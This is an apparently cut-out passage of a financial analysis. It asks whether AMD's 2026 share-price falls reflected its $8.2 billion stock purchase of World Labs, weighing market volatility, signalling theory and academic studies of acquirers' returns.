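It is not unusual for AMD to trail the chip index by 2 points over two days. *AMD Falls 5.6% on World Labs Purchase Day* (Coleman, 2026) reports that by mid-November, AMD's shares had fallen at least 5.6% in a day 19 times in a year, or about one trading day in 13. If AMD's daily returns followed a bell curve, that would mean a standard deviation (a measure of the typical daily swing) of nearly 4%. If half of the variance comes from the sector, the part specific to AMD has a standard deviation of about 2.8% a day, or 4% over two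 days. On those assumptions, AMD would trail the index by 2 points or more in about three out of ten two-day periods, even with no news.

Investors may have disliked the deal a little, but the evidence is too weak to say that they did. Minute-by-minute prices from Monday evening and Tuesday morning could give a clearer answer, because less unrelated news arrives in an hour than in two days.

### Is the deal big enough to explain a 4% fall?

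Even leaving the timing aside, the deal is too small to explain a 4% fall in AMD's shares. 钛媒体 put AMD's market capitalisation at $999.5 billion on Monday morning, when the price was $612.29, so it was about $1.03 trillion at Friday's close. A 4% fall would be $41 billion, five times what AMD agreed to pay for World Labs.

In the worst case for the purchase itself, World Labs is worth nothing and AMD pays $8.2 billion in shares for it. AMD is still worth $1,030 billion, but World Labs' former owners hold $8.2 billion of that. The existing shareholders are left with $1,021.8 billion, so their shares fall by 0.8%.

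| What World Labs is really worth | Loss to AMD's existing shareholders | Fall in AMD's share price |
|---|---|---|
| $8.2 billion | None | None |
| $5 billion | $3.2 billion | 0.3% |
| $2 billion | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |
| Nothing | $8.2 billion | 0.8% |

Overpayment therefore explains less than one percentage point of a fall, however bad the purchase was. The $5 billion row is a more realistic case of overpayment, since it uses the valuation the press reported for World Labs in early 2026. It would account for less than a tenth of a 4% fall.

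Dilution cannot explain the difference, because the loss in the bottom row of the table already includes the effect of the new shares. Adding a separate percentage for dilution would count the same loss twice.

The gap that opened up on Tuesday and Wednesday, two per cent of AMD's value, was about $20 billion, or nearly two and a half times the price of World Labs. If the gap was a reaction to the deal, investors must have changed their minds about the rest of AMD as well.

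AMD's shares might have fallen because some investors took the purchase as a sign that AMD's own software was further behind Nvidia's than they had thought, or that its managers were losing focus. A loss of this kind can exceed the purchase price. If investors lower their estimate of the value of AMD's chip business by 2%, AMD loses about $20 billion in market value, whether it paid $8 billion or $800 million for World Labs. This explanation needs separate evidence, such as analysts cutting their forecasts for AMD's chip sales after the announcement. The analysts Singal quoted, however, expected the deal to help AMD against Nvidia.

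### Does paying in shares suggest that they are overpriced?

A company's managers usually know more about its prospects than investors do. If they pay with shares instead of cash, investors may suspect that the managers think the shares are overvalued. That suspicion could also lower the value of the whole company, so it could help explain the fall even if the deal was small relative to AMD.

Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf worked out the argument in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). In their main example, a company's existing assets are worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability. Only the managers know which. The company would have to issue new shares to fund a $100 million project, which would add $20 million of value if the existing assets are worth $150 million and $10 million if they are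 worth $50 million.

Suppose investors expect the company to issue shares whether it is strong or weak. They value it, with the project, at $115 million, the average of $170 million and $60 million. After putting in $100 million, the new investors own 100/215 of the company, or about 47%. If the company is the strong one, it is now worth $270 million, and the old shareholders' 53% is worth about $144 million, less than the $150 million they would have had if the company had done nothing.

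Managers who act for the old shareholders will therefore turn down this good project when the company is strong, so only the weak company issues shares. Investors understand this, so they value the company at $60 million when it announces a share issue. Before the decision they would have valued it at $105 million, the average of $150 million and $60 million. The announcement cuts the company's value by 43%, even though the project is profitable.

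AMD fits the theory in one respect, because its shares had nearly tripled in nine months and its market capitalisation had just passed $1 trillion. Its managers could reasonably have wanted to pay in shares while the price was high.

But if AMD's managers had believed in September that the shares were about to fall, they would have gained more by fixing the number of shares at signing, as AMD did for Xilinx. The fixed-value formula let AMD benefit only from overpricing that lasted into November.

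The gain from paying in overpriced shares would also have been small. Managers who thought AMD was 20% overpriced would expect to save its shareholders about $1.6 billion, less than 0.2% of AMD's value, by paying $8.2 billion in shares instead of cash. That is a weak motive for choosing shares, and AMD had ordinary reasons to prefer them. Paying in shares lets it keep its cash for other uses and gives the new employees a stake in the company.

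### What usually happens to a buyer's share price?

Researchers have measured abnormal returns around thousands of takeover announcements and found that the returns depend as much on whether the target is listed or private as on how the buyer pays.

Nickolaos Travlos studied 167 takeovers of listed companies between 1972 and 1981 in *Corporate Takeover Bids, Methods of Payment, and Bidding Firms' Stock Returns* (1987). Buyers that paid entirely in shares had an average abnormal return of −1.47% over two days. Those that paid cash averaged +0.24%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference fits Myers and Majluf's theory well, since the takeover news was similar in both groups but only one was issuing shares.

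Saeyoung Chang studied takeovers from 1981 to 1992 in *Takeovers of Privately Held Targets, Methods of Payment, and Bidder Returns* (1998). Buyers that paid in shares gained 2.64% on average when the target was private and lost 2.46% when it was listed. Buyers that paid cash had returns close to zero for both kinds of target.

In *What Do Returns to Acquiring Firms Tell Us?* (2002), Kathleen Fuller, Jeffry Netter and Mike Stegemoller studied 3,135 takeovers between 1990 and 2000 by companies that made at least five within three years. Comparing the same buyers across different targets makes it less likely that the results come from better companies choosing private targets. Over five days, buyers gained about 2% on average when they bought a private company and lost about 1% when they bought a listed one. For private targets, the gains were larger when the buyer paid in shares and when the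 target was large relative to the buyer.

| Study | Days measured | Payment | Listed target | Private target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travlos | 2 | Shares | −1.47% | Not studied |
| Chang | 2 | Shares | −2.46% | +2.64% |
| Fuller, Netter and Stegemoller | 5 | All kinds | About −1% | About +2% |

The evidence that buyers' shares fall when they pay in stock comes from purchases of public companies. World Labs was private, so that evidence was not a reason to expect AMD's shares to fall simply because it was paying in stock.

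That doesn't mean AMD's shares should have risen by 2% or more. Most buyers in these studies were much smaller than AMD, and their purchases were larger relative to their own size. If a $1 billion company buys a private business for $100 million and its shares rise 2.64%, investors are valuing the business at about $26 million more than the company paid, which is plausible. The same percentage rise would have added about $26 billion to AMD's value, so AMD would have needed to get something like $34 billion of value from a company it bought for $8.2 billion.

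Large buyers have also tended to do worse. In *Firm Size and the Gains from Acquisitions* (2004), Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz examined 12,023 purchases between 1980 and 2001. Small buyers' announcement returns were about two percentage points higher than large buyers', whether the target was listed or private and however the buyer paid.

Researchers' explanations for why buyers gain from acquiring private companies apply only partly to AMD. Chang suggested that a private company's few owners become large shareholders of the buyer and monitor its managers. World Labs' owners together received less than 1% of AMD, too little to have that effect. Fuller and her colleagues suggested that private owners accept a lower price because they have few other ways to sell, but World Labs had raised $1 billion seven months earlier and was probably not in a hurry to sell.

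Another explanation fits AMD better. Before owners of a private company accept a buyer's shares, they can study the buyer closely, using information the public does not have. If experienced investors such as Fidelity were willing to take AMD shares and hold them for months, that was mildly reassuring about AMD's value and works against the bad signal in Myers and Majluf's theory.

Trading by hedge funds also makes deals for listed targets look worse. When a listed company agrees to sell itself for a fixed number of the buyer's shares, some funds buy the target's shares and bet against the buyer's, to profit from the gap between the two prices. This pushes the buyer's share price down regardless of the deal's quality. In *Price Pressure around Mergers* (2004), Mark Mitchell, Todd Pulvino and Erik Stafford attributed nearly half of the usual fall in the buyer's share price in such deals to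 this trading. World Labs had no listed shares, so funds could not make this trade when AMD bought it.

These studies suggest that an acquisition announcement by a buyer of AMD's size has too small an effect to see in a single day's share price. AMD's share-price move on 29 September was roughly consistent with this.

### What moved AMD's shares in October and November?

AMD's shares closed at a record $649.42 on 6 October, about 7% above their price just before the deal became public. The purchase was too small to account for that gain, which was worth about $65 billion, or for Monday's fall, so neither move shows whether investors liked the deal.

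Two days later, the shares fell 3.9% during trading to $620.68 (Bannon, 2026, *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 3.9%*). By then, investors had known about the deal for more than a week, and AMD was still trading above its price on the evening of the announcement, so this fall was probably not a reaction to the deal, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

Much larger swings followed:

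| Date | AMD's share price | Change | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | $649.42 | | Record close |
| 22 October, during trading | $507.93 | −8.1% | |
| 28 October | $578.44 | | |
| 29 October | $566.42 | −2.1% | |
| 30 October | $504.80 | −10.9% | Investors selling AI chip shares |
| 2 November | $466.84 | −7.5% | Day before AMD's results |
| 12 November | About $588 | | Day before the deal closed |
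| 13 November | About $537 | −8.8% | Deal closed |
| 16 November | About $507 | −5.6% | 33 of 34 other large chip companies fell |

The October prices come from Kearing (2026), *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 8.1%*; Edgeman (2026), *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Falls 2.1%*; and EconoTimes' report on AMD's record quarter. The November closes are calculated from Coleman's percentages by working back from a price 22% below the record.

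On those figures, the new AMD shares were worth about $8.0 billion when the deal closed, more than in the illustrative calculation based on $547. The share price also recovered in early November, which makes $547 a more plausible ten-day average than it seemed from the first three prices in the window.

Concerns about AI spending and rival chipmakers' results explain these swings much better than the World Labs purchase does. *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Intel's weak fourth-quarter forecast led to the steepest fall in its shares in decades. Investors also sold AI chip shares in the week before AMD's own results. AMD then forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, above the $16.2 billion analysts expected. News like this affects investors' estimates of AMD's profits for years ahead, so it can easily move the shares by 5% or 10%.

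AMD's shares had also moved this much before the deal. On 5 August they fell 6.6% during trading after a disappointing revenue forecast, according to Reuters' *AMD falls as investors demand bigger AI payoff* (2026). SpaceX had also decided to build its computing infrastructure entirely with Nvidia's chips. The fall took about $59 billion off AMD's market value, seven times the price of World Labs.

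### Were the November falls a verdict on the deal?

AMD's shares fell 8.8% on 13 November, the day the purchase closed, and 5.6% on 16 November, the day AMD announced the completion. The title of Coleman's article mentions the second fall alongside the purchase, but the article describes a broad selloff of chip shares and gives figures that can be used to calculate an abnormal return for the 16th.

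AMD fell about 0.5 percentage points more than the median large chip company, which fell 5.1% that day. That difference is tiny for a share as volatile as AMD. Intel fell 7.0% and Marvell 7.3%. Investors were waiting for Nvidia's results on Tuesday and for Anthropic's shares to start trading on Thursday, either of which could have changed their view of the whole industry.

Fewer comparisons are available for 13 November, but AMD lost about $84 billion of market value that day, ten times the price of World Labs. AMD also did not announce the completion until the following Monday.

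The completion was little news, because investors already expected it by the end of the year. The main new fact was the number of shares AMD issued, which was perhaps 1.6 million more than its September share price implied, or about 0.1% of the company. Investors who knew the formula could have estimated most of that difference in advance. World Labs' former owners are also unlikely to have pushed the price down by selling, because their new shares had resale restrictions.

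AMD's shares fell again on 4 December, by nearly 9% to $448.31 in morning trading. Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron each fell nearly 8%, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). At that price, AMD's shares were about 26% below their level just before the announcement. Even if World Labs were worthless, that would explain less than one percentage point of the decline.
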